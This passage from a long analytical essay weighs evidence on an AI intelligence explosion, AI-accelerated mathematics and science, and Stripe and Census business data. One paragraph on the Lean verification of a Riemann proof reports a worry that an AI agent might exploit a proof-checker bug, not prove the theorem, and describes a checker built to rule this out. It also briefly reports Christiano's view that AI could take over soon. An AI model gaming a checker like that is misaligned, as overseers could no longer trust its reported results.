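In *Illustration 2*, a = 0.2 and b = 1, so r = 0.2. Each doubling takes 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 21, 36 and 63 months. Progress keeps slowing, even though AI is doing all the research and improving itself throughout.

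*r* determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 years instead of eight. An *r* above 1 is therefore not enough to support a forecast of an explosion within months.

No real loop could complete infinitely many doublings. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can become infinite at a fixed date only if the generation time, the time each pass through the loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. He points out that growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, if successive six-month generations multiply software efficiency by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the software is 32,768 times as efficient after two and a half years. That would be an intelligence explosion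 by any practical standard, but not a mathematical singularity.

### What the model leaves out

The standard model assumes that research effort keeps pace with software. It leaves out the other obstacles that Chan and colleagues list, including a shortage of chips, slow training runs and tasks that are hard to automate.

To include these limits, let *s* be the share of each software doubling that reaches research effort, so that when software doubles, effort rises by a factor of 2^s. The standard model sets *s* to 1. In general, growth accelerates only if

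r × s > 1.

Most of the disagreement is over chips. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the AI researchers without adding chips multiplies effort by only 2^0.55, so *s* is 0.55 and *r* has to exceed 1.8 for an explosion. Chan and colleagues put *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9, so for most of that range the chip limit alone would change the predicted outcome from an explosion to a slowdown.

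Eth and Davidson answer this well by pointing out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, both terms in Greenblatt's formula double and *s* returns to 1.

This answer depends on small experiments remaining useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5 at small scale. They give an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the company gets more chips. Two of those colleagues, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried in 2025 to estimate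 how far extra researchers can make up for missing chips, but the results were inconclusive.

Fixed delays are easier to add to the model. Suppose each doubling needs a training run that takes three months however good the software is. In Illustration 1, doublings get shorter until they reach three months, after ten doublings. Growth is then exponential again, at four doublings a year. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, adds that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next arrive sooner, and that checking whether a new system is better may become more expensive.

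The last omission is tasks AI can't do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the usual model treats better AI as if it only added more researchers. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, which lets a company run more copies of an AI on its chips, from capability, which lets AI do more kinds of research task. Efficiency gains don't help much with a task that none of the copies can do, and the speed of research then depends on the people who still do it.

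### Naam's calculation

Ramez Naam is normally an optimist about technology and predicted cheap solar power early. In his September essay, he accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. He writes that, on the best current data, the feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself".

The economics writer Noah Smith published the essay on his blog and later summarised the debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). By Smith's account, Naam made four arguments. First, OpenAI's own data show that AI can automate only short chunks of the research process. Second, each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less than the last. Third, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Fourth, AI progress has not yet accelerated.

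Naam also compares measured progress with the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's time horizons, which measure the longest tasks a model can finish by how long they take a person. He concludes that the real world looks nothing like the scenario or METR's tests, because real research is harder than benchmarks. He is probably right that tidy tests overstate what the models can do. But *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would be speeding up algorithmic progress by 50% by early 2026, and METR's figures imply an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times at Anthropic in October. By that measure, the scenario's prediction was early by months rather than years. Being roughly right so far doesn't make the scenario's ending likely, because that depends on the feedback loop becoming much stronger in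 2027.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which all the authors of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* belong. Their version of *r* × *s* has three inputs:

- *Returns to research.* Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
- *Capability gained from software.* Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index.
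- *Research effort gained from capability.* The authors have almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

If *r* is 1, effort has to double whenever software doubles. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore about double research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues express as at least 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

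4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. Each doubling of software then multiplies effort by about 1.5, so *s* is 0.56. The paper concludes that the loop is not yet sustaining itself, but that it is getting stronger.

By this calculation, the loop has to become only 1.8 times as strong, much less than Naam's 5 to 10. However, the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also offer a method that doesn't rely on what staff believe. Past data suggest that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 16–35% more copies of the same model. How much those copies help depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI. If it is a tenth, then

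s = 0.1 × (0.15 to 0.3) × 6.5 ≈ 0.1 to 0.2,

where 0.15 to 0.3 is the value of a point in logarithms and 6.5 is the number of points gained each time software efficiency grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. The loop would then have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger, exactly Naam's range.

But the share of research spending that goes on running AI won't necessarily stay at a tenth. Companies don't publish it, but OpenAI reported in July that the part of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the share rose to half, the same formula would give an *s* of about 0.5 to 1. So even if Naam's figure was right in September, it could be badly out of date a year later.

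It also doesn't answer his own question about fully autonomous self-improvement. The inputs describe research in which people still make most decisions, so they show how strong the loop is now. One would expect a low figure before full automation, whether or not an explosion follows.

### The case for a strong loop

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, looks at what happens after full automation. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which means *r* is above 1. If so, the loop could overcome diminishing returns without more chips.

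Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their simulation holds chips fixed and makes AI's research labour proportional to the level of software, so *s* is 1 by assumption. The result depends on how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, on *r*, and on how far software is from its physical limits. The initial speed-up is a one-time gain, and only *r* determines whether the pace then rises or falls. Even with a high *r*, the explosion ends when software gets close to its physical limits.

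Davidson and Houlden say that both papers rely heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2024. Agreement between Forethought and Epoch AI on *r* is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two. Epoch AI's estimates of software progress have also moved. In 2024 it put progress in pretraining at about 3 times a year, and in 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, estimated 10 times for the whole process. With effort tripling each year, the later estimate would give an *r* of

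ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1.

An *r* of 2.1 multiplied by Cunningham and colleagues' *s* of 0.56 gives about 1.2, which is above the threshold. Their negative conclusion therefore depends partly on their choice of 1 for *r*. They defend that choice because the figures for software and effort come from about the same period, while effort may have grown faster since then. If the fourfold productivity figure is as inflated as they think, even an *r* of 2.1 is too low to reach the threshold.

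Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on what happened in mathematics. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. AI went from bad to superb at mathematics because models can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and he thinks AI research has many such problems.

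A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that deciding what to measure is most of the work. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures, such as pretraining loss or how fast a model learns a video game it has never seen. He also cited a study of datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic data, work that machine-learning researchers do and AI could take over.

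Cunningham and colleagues argue that the importance of data counts against acceleration. They think filtering data gives a one-time boost, while AI may be able to keep producing data for later stages of training. Patel's argument is convincing for tasks with a clear score, but weaker for deciding which new direction is worth a year of work, where a mistake may take months to show.

Revenue can also strengthen the loop, because better models earn money that buys the chips and data to produce still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could cause acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. This process is slower, though, because companies have to build the chips and data centres. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

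### What November changed

Naam's argument that progress is not accelerating has been weakened more by later evidence than his other three. He made it before METR published its findings from Anthropic and before OpenAI released its loss record, both of which show faster progress inside a leading company. The public indexes have stayed closer to their earlier trends, so his claim was more reasonable for anyone who had only those.

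Naam's argument about diminishing returns is stronger. In the same debate, Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. The standard model already includes this growing difficulty as *b*, and an explosion depends on whether *a* × *s* is larger than *b*.

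Naam's claim that AI automates only short chunks of research has weakened a little, because Anthropic's staff reported early signs of autonomous work in some parts of training. But Theo Jaffee, another sceptic, points out that in OpenAI's data even small research tasks are not yet fully automated.

One can also put METR's figures into Cunningham and colleagues' model. The table spreads each estimate over the same 16 index points and treats faster progress as an equal rise in research effort. The last column shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be if *r* is 1.

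| How much AI has multiplied research effort | *s* | Times stronger needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (staff estimate at face value) | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2.1 times (the same estimate, in Greenblatt's formula with chips fixed) | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 times (implied by METR's findings) | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 1.3 times (the most Greenblatt expected in 2026) | 0.11 | 9.4 |

The November measurement therefore moves the loop to just outside the favourable end of Naam's range. On average, the speed-up is still too small to sustain itself, though it surprised many forecasters.

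But the average may be misleading. If AI gave little help at first and the whole 1.7-fold gain came in the last eight points, *s* would now be about 0.43, and the loop would need to be only 2.3 times as strong. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising, as one would expect if a model has to reach a certain level before it is much use in research.

Smith's summary on 20 November, two weeks after METR's report, repeats Naam's arguments unchanged and adds a follow-up in which Naam argues that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. In the original essay, Naam noted that forecasters keep underestimating AI and wrote, "I could well be next." Others changed their views considerably. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and that he wants a pause.

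The remaining disagreement is smaller than such statements suggest. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) featured Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Epoch AI's 2024 survey of ways to estimate returns to research. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gives about 20%, though he doesn't expect full automation until around 2040. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

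### The number to measure

The two sides disagree most about *s*, the extra research effort that comes from better software. Estimates of *r* for the largest models run from about 0.8 to 2.1, so the highest is less than three times the lowest. Estimates of today's *s* run from about 0.1 to 0.56, and Forethought's simulation assumes it will be 1. The dispute about chips is also about *s*, because a chip shortage would keep *s* well below 1 even after AI could do every research task.

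AI companies could narrow the range without revealing how they train their models. Cunningham and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues, ask them to publish how they divide their research spending. They also ask what share of the companies' technical advances comes from AI. The most direct test of the chip limit would be to randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power. That would be expensive, so the paper suggests using AI labour instead of extra people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little progress, chips are the bottleneck.

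A company could also test successive models on its own staff. Opus 4.8 scores one index point above Opus 4.7, so if *r* is 1, researchers using Opus 4.8 would have to get at least 15% more done than those using Opus 4.7 for the loop to sustain itself. Random differences between teams could easily hide a gap of that size, so a trial of models several points apart would work better. Participants would not have to give up AI, which many developers refused to do in METR's last productivity experiment.

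## Is science accelerating?

Science can accelerate only if something overcomes the trend with which Clark began his argument to the IMF, that countries need more and more researchers to keep up the same pace of progress. Economists describe this trend as a fall in *research productivity*, the amount of progress obtained per unit of research effort. The standard work is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They start from an identity:

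rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures it in several fields, and its best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, or grew about 35% a year. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing companies' total spending on chip research by the wage of a skilled worker. By 2014 this number was 18 times as large as in 1971, but chips were still improving by 35% a year. Each researcher was therefore contributing about an eighteenth as much, a fall of nearly 7% a year.

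"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found declines in research productivity in farming and medicine too. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. At that rate, if AI doubled the effective number of researchers once and then stopped improving, it would make up for only 13 years of decline.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so the number of transistors each researcher *added* rose enormously. Percentages make sense for studying economic growth, but less sense for a field like mathematics, where nobody expects the number of theorems to grow by a fixed percentage each year.

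Teresa Fort and colleagues challenge the interpretation more directly in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They followed American firms and their patents over 46 years and found that researchers were producing more patents each. They also found that the link between patents and a firm's growth was fairly stable, and that growth had weakened for reasons unrelated to patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, but if Fort and colleagues are right, many more new ideas from AI might do less for the economy than Clark expects.

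### OpenAI's 722 papers

The evidence of acceleration is strongest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by a model it had not yet released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

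OpenAI said the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*. That is about 234 complete solutions, or one for every 17 problems it tried. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, a complete solution cost

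17 × ($100 to $1,000) = $1,700 to $17,000.

Even the higher figure is far less than a university mathematician's annual salary, and some of these problems had been unsolved for decades.

Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier research. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. This check doesn't show that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in the collection did.

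Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, which AI can search for in bulk. Most of the others were general proofs.

Kahn treats the release as a hint of runaway scientific progress. It does show an enormous jump in output, but a backlog could also explain that. Mathematicians had spent decades collecting problems they could state but not solve, and a new kind of solver will quickly clear the ones within its reach. After that, progress depends on whether the next model can solve many of the problems this one couldn't.

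### Thirty-two of the top hundred

The best attempt to compare 2026 with earlier years is a count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026). Of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, 32 were solved in the six months before December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. That is a rate of 64 a year, 16 times the previous single-year record of four.

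The list of problems is fixed, and at most 68 are still open. At 64 a year, they would run out in about 13 months. The count can therefore show that mathematics sped up in 2026, but it will soon be unable to show whether mathematics is still speeding up.

djbinder chose the problems that papers mention most often. This method is hard to manipulate and doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it favours problems that are old, have a name, or serve as an assumption in other work. It also gives every problem the same weight, and it can count a single breakthrough more than once because closely related conjectures may be listed separately.

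Other groups have tried to rank problems by importance instead. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) used language models to compare pairs of problems on criteria such as how central they are to their field and how much a solution would affect other fields. Its compilers warn that the ranking is neither an expert consensus nor a forecast. OpenAI's October papers included claimed proofs for 90 entries on this list, so the wave is visible under either method. Epoch AI, which describes its own set of open problems in *About FrontierMath*, asked an editorial board of mathematicians to help sort results into tiers of significance.

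A list of old problems cannot capture new questions, new theories, or how well anyone understands the answers. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk given at OpenAI, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) imagines an extreme future in which AI becomes robustly superhuman at mathematics and mathematical progress stalls anyway. He presents this as a story rather than a prediction, and it makes sense only if progress means more than proving more theorems.

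### What AI did and what people did

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula predicts how many primes lie below a number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the prediction is never wrong by much more than √*x*. For example, about 1.8 × 10²² primes lie below 10²⁴, and the error would be at most around 10¹², ignoring some smaller factors.

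Before October 2026, nobody could prove an error limit of the form *x* to any fixed power below 1. One of OpenAI's October papers, 199 pages long, proved a limit of about *x* to the power 7/8, which is 10²¹ in the same example. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure to produce this paper, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed much more computing power than the others. Six and a half weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, having used internal Claude models to find it. His proof lowered the error limit in the example by a further factor of a billion.

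Alpöge says he directed the early work, using a sense of where to look that had taken him years of study to acquire. He had seen how two different ideas combined in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then took the lead, suggesting the steps that surprised him most and doing much of the remaining work.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. This is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Nobody could read it all, but volunteers verified it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

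1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

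The fourth check mattered more than it would have a year earlier, because during 2026 AI helped people find several bugs in Lean's checkers. Some began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. The programmer Joachim Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. But he had just built a checker to rule it out, as he recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026). The checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

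AI needed less human help to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a computer gets *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions on up to three variables each, and has to decide whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but according to the hypothesis, the time any method needs must still grow exponentially, by at least some fixed factor above 1 per variable on average. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, so its average factor shrinks towards 1 as *n* grows.

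OpenAI released its refutation with a Lean proof on 26 October, and researchers posted simpler versions within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. People contributed mostly before and after the discovery. They stated the hypothesis precisely in the 1990s and used it to show that many other problems are hard, and they now have to work out which of those results still hold.

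In both cases, people had already defined the question precisely enough for a machine to check an answer. Most scientific questions are vaguer, and deciding exactly what to ask is a large part of the work.

These results have had little effect outside mathematics so far. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October papers. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, from *n* log *n* steps to *n*(log *n*)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that would save less than a trillionth of the work. Aaronson still expects some of the papers to have practical value once people understand the ideas and apply them elsewhere. Some pure mathematics has become useful this way, though often after decades. Number theory, for example, now underpins much of the internet's encryption.

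### Physics, proteins, drugs and laboratories

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) makes the common argument that the ability behind these results could also speed up discovery in medicine and engineering. Theoretical physics is the closest test of this, because much of it is mathematics. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, and it got the final answer right on 49, for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers seemed wrong until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions.

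A typical problem in the test would take a world expert about a day or less. This is strong evidence that one step of research has become faster, since a physicist who needs thirty such calculations for a project could save a month. But the physicist would still have to choose the calculations, and testing whether a new theory describes nature may require a particle accelerator or a telescope.

In biology, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins that attach to chosen targets. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in this way. About 11% of the designs did so in the laboratory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). If every design has the same independent chance, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a

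1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90%

chance of finding at least one that works.

In 2024, Google DeepMind reported success rates of between 9% and 88%, depending on the target, for AlphaProteo, a system built for this one task. OpenAI's 11% is therefore not a record, and specialised models helped by supplying sequences and choosing candidates. The result is better evidence for Clark's point that one general model can now contribute to many sciences than for protein design having become faster. Attaching to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine, which has to be safe and help patients.

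Clark told the IMF that drugs designed largely by AI are already in trials. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says it went from choosing a biological target to having a candidate drug in about 18 months, which is quick. Tests in people began in late 2021. The first results on whether the drug works appeared in 2025, when Xu, Ren and colleagues published *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo had lost about 20. This is promising, but the trial was small, and by then testing had taken about twice as long as the design.

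Speed also matters less if most candidates fail. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. The industry's usual rate is well below that. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is close to the usual rate. The sample was small and the drugs came from older AI systems. Still, the results suggest that AI became good at designing molecules with the right chemical properties before it became good at choosing which part of a disease to attack.

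Automated laboratories address the slow part of science more directly. Clark said that AI systems can increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely, and he expects this to speed up work on batteries and fuel cells. In an early example from 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called the A-Lab reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the software had misinterpreted the measurements. The robots had done months of mixing and heating in less than three weeks, but the laboratory had trouble identifying what they had made.

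All four cases therefore show individual steps in research getting faster, but none yet shows faster discovery from start to finish, except perhaps in the parts of theoretical physics where a calculation is the whole discovery.

### Why mathematics may be special

Mathematicians can check a proof without physical experiments. A computer verified 17 million lines of argument about prime numbers in a day, while doctors must wait five years to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over that period. Quick checks allow the practice in training that Patel emphasised, and they also let a model test its own attempts at a new problem.

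If this explanation is right, discovery should have sped up most where results are easy to check. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note hosted by METR, partly tests this. It collects every public series it could find on the pace of discovery up to mid-August and looks for a change in slope in 2026. The table shows some of these series.

| What the series counts | Earlier pace | 2026 |
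|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| New preprints in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Solutions to Ben Green's 100 open problems in mathematics | Just under 2 a year | Three full or partial solutions, two of them with AI |
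| Strength of the chess engine Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 Elo points a year | No change in trend |
| Best known exponent for multiplying large matrices | Down by 0.0024 since 2010 | No new record |

Security flaws fit the explanation well, because a researcher can confirm one by running an attack. But counting flaws can exaggerate progress. Most of the cURL flaws with an AI label were of low severity. In the first half of 2026, the number of recorded flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose by 10%.

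Being easy to check seems to help a great deal, but the last two rows show that it isn't enough. Anyone can test a chess engine by having it play thousands of games, and a proof about matrix multiplication can be checked like any other. Yet neither series had sped up, nor had several others that measure how efficient algorithms are. The note's authors call this "somewhat of a puzzle". They suggest that people may have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it for these problems, that language models may be poorly suited to some problems, or that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms to themselves.

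In August, the authors could say only that mathematics had probably accelerated. They found three AI-assisted solutions in lists of open problems. The long list of problems left by Paul Erdős was hard to use because researchers had already been solving them faster since 2024. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, though some of these changes came from rediscovering proofs that were years old. Four months later, OpenAI's papers and djbinder's count make the change clear without careful statistics. The flat series in the table could also turn upwards that quickly, so they are weak evidence of a lasting limit.

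### Could laboratories catch up?

Defenders of a broad acceleration reply that slow experiments take so long partly because people do them. A robot can work through the night, run hundreds of tests at once and pass the results to an AI that plans the next round. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. After six rounds, it had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The problem closely resembled one in mathematics because each test was cheap and produced a number the AI could try to improve.

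Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of many proteins in minutes, while a laboratory might need months or years to determine one. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that researchers had measured over half a century. Researchers have no comparable data for most questions about living patients, and a simulation's predictions remain hypotheses until someone can check them against real results.

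A field can also accelerate without each project becoming faster. Suppose companies start trials of 100 drugs a year, each drug takes eight years to test, and 10 of them eventually succeed. If AI doubled the success rate by choosing better candidates, 20 would succeed. Medicine would progress twice as fast, even though each drug still took eight years to test. The public would see no benefit for most of that time, because the first drugs chosen with AI would still be in testing.

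This is probably the best argument that science could accelerate even if experiments stay slow. It depends on AI being right more often about which ideas will work, rather than on it producing more ideas. The 40% success rate in the second phase of trials does not show this yet, but newer models may do better.

### What would count as evidence

A general acceleration should appear in fields where AI can't easily check results, but it is hardest to measure there. Physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work by its quality, and according to the August note, fields with a single number to track usually have one because their results are easy to check. The available statistics therefore come disproportionately from the fields where AI has the greatest advantage, and averaging them would overestimate how much science as a whole has sped up.

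More papers wouldn't settle the question either. Combinatorics preprints doubled in half a year, but that could happen if AI merely made mediocre papers easier to write. Researchers in fields such as chemistry or neuroscience could create a better test by agreeing now on a list of important open questions and on what would count as an answer, as mathematicians did long before AI. A sudden rise in the number of answers that other laboratories could reproduce would then be strong evidence that science was accelerating.

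Economists could also repeat the calculation by Bloom and colleagues for chips, crops and medicine. They would have to count AI's work as research effort, because otherwise a company that replaced 100 scientists with an expensive AI system would appear to have made its remaining staff much more productive. Progress could accelerate even as research productivity fell. For example, if farming research effort, including AI's, rose tenfold and crop yields improved twice as fast, research productivity would have fallen by a factor of five.

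A drug that AI designs in 2026 is unlikely to reach patients before the early 2030s, but it could finish phase 2 trials several years earlier. If 60% or 70% of such drugs passed that phase instead of about 40%, it would be the first good sign that AI had sped up discovery in a field where nobody can check the answer on a computer.

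## Is the economy accelerating?

Stripe's founders base their claim of a break in trend on data from their own customers. The American government measures new firms, output and working hours for the whole country, so anyone can check whether those figures also turned upwards.

### What Stripe saw

Stripe gave Kahn three figures for the change it noticed from January 2026. Incorporations through Atlas, its product for setting up companies in Delaware, more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% from the year before, its biggest increase ever. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median business that joined in 2025 had earned at the same stage.

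If AI only made it easier to register a company, Stripe would gain many customers who sell almost nothing, and the median would probably fall.

All three figures could rise without any change in the wider economy. Atlas now handles over a quarter of all Delaware incorporations, according to Stripe's August letter. Suppose Delaware registers 1,000 companies a month and Atlas handles 260 of them, up from 130 a year earlier. That doubling could mean that Delaware's total also doubled, from 500 a month, or that the total stayed at 1,000 and founders moved to Atlas from lawyers and rival services.

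Stripe's customers are also unusual. Of the 50 companies on *Forbes*'s list of leading AI firms, 88% build on Stripe, and the share of its revenue from AI and crypto companies is more than doubling each year. An AI start-up that sells thousands of subscriptions in its first month can raise the average for new customers, and enough such start-ups will raise the median. The data leave out new businesses that don't use Stripe, such as a plumber who takes bank transfers. Stripe's founders admit that there are "selection effects", since innovative businesses are more likely to choose the company.

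Some of the surge may be Stripe's own success. The newsletter Fintech Brain Food points out that Stripe's net revenue is growing almost twice as fast as that of Adyen, a Dutch rival. Adyen mostly serves larger merchants, so the gap could also mean that the boom is among small firms. But Stripe was already growing quickly before the supposed singularity. Primack and Lawler report that payments through Stripe rose 34% in 2025, to $1.9 trillion. Its net revenue rose 41% in the first half of 2026. Payments and net revenue are different measures, but these figures look more like a fast-growing company getting somewhat faster than like a new era.

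### What the Census Bureau counts

The best national check is a monthly count of applications for the tax number that an American business needs to hire staff and for many other purposes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) counted 531,423 applications in June, of which only 35,695 gave a date for paying the first wages. An application is a weaker sign of a new business than a Stripe account that is taking payments, because many applicants never start trading.

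The number of business applications did not change sharply at the start of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2025) lists 535,041 applications for November 2025, and there were 496,443 in February 2026. The latest figure, from the bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of 12 November, is 501,609 for October. The bureau revised its seasonal adjustments in early 2026, so small differences mean little, but a 50% jump like Stripe's would show clearly in these figures.

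The 20% rise in one-person firms that the Nasdaq Economic Institute reported comes from the same data. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that the institute measured the rise from early 2025. The total was already as high in November 2025 as in any of these later months, so most of the rise seems to have come before the Collisons' date.

AI explains only part of the rise in business applications. Changes in tax policy also pushed people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register as businesses. Retailers can greatly affect the total. In February, retail applications fell by about 32,000, slightly more than total applications did, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026).

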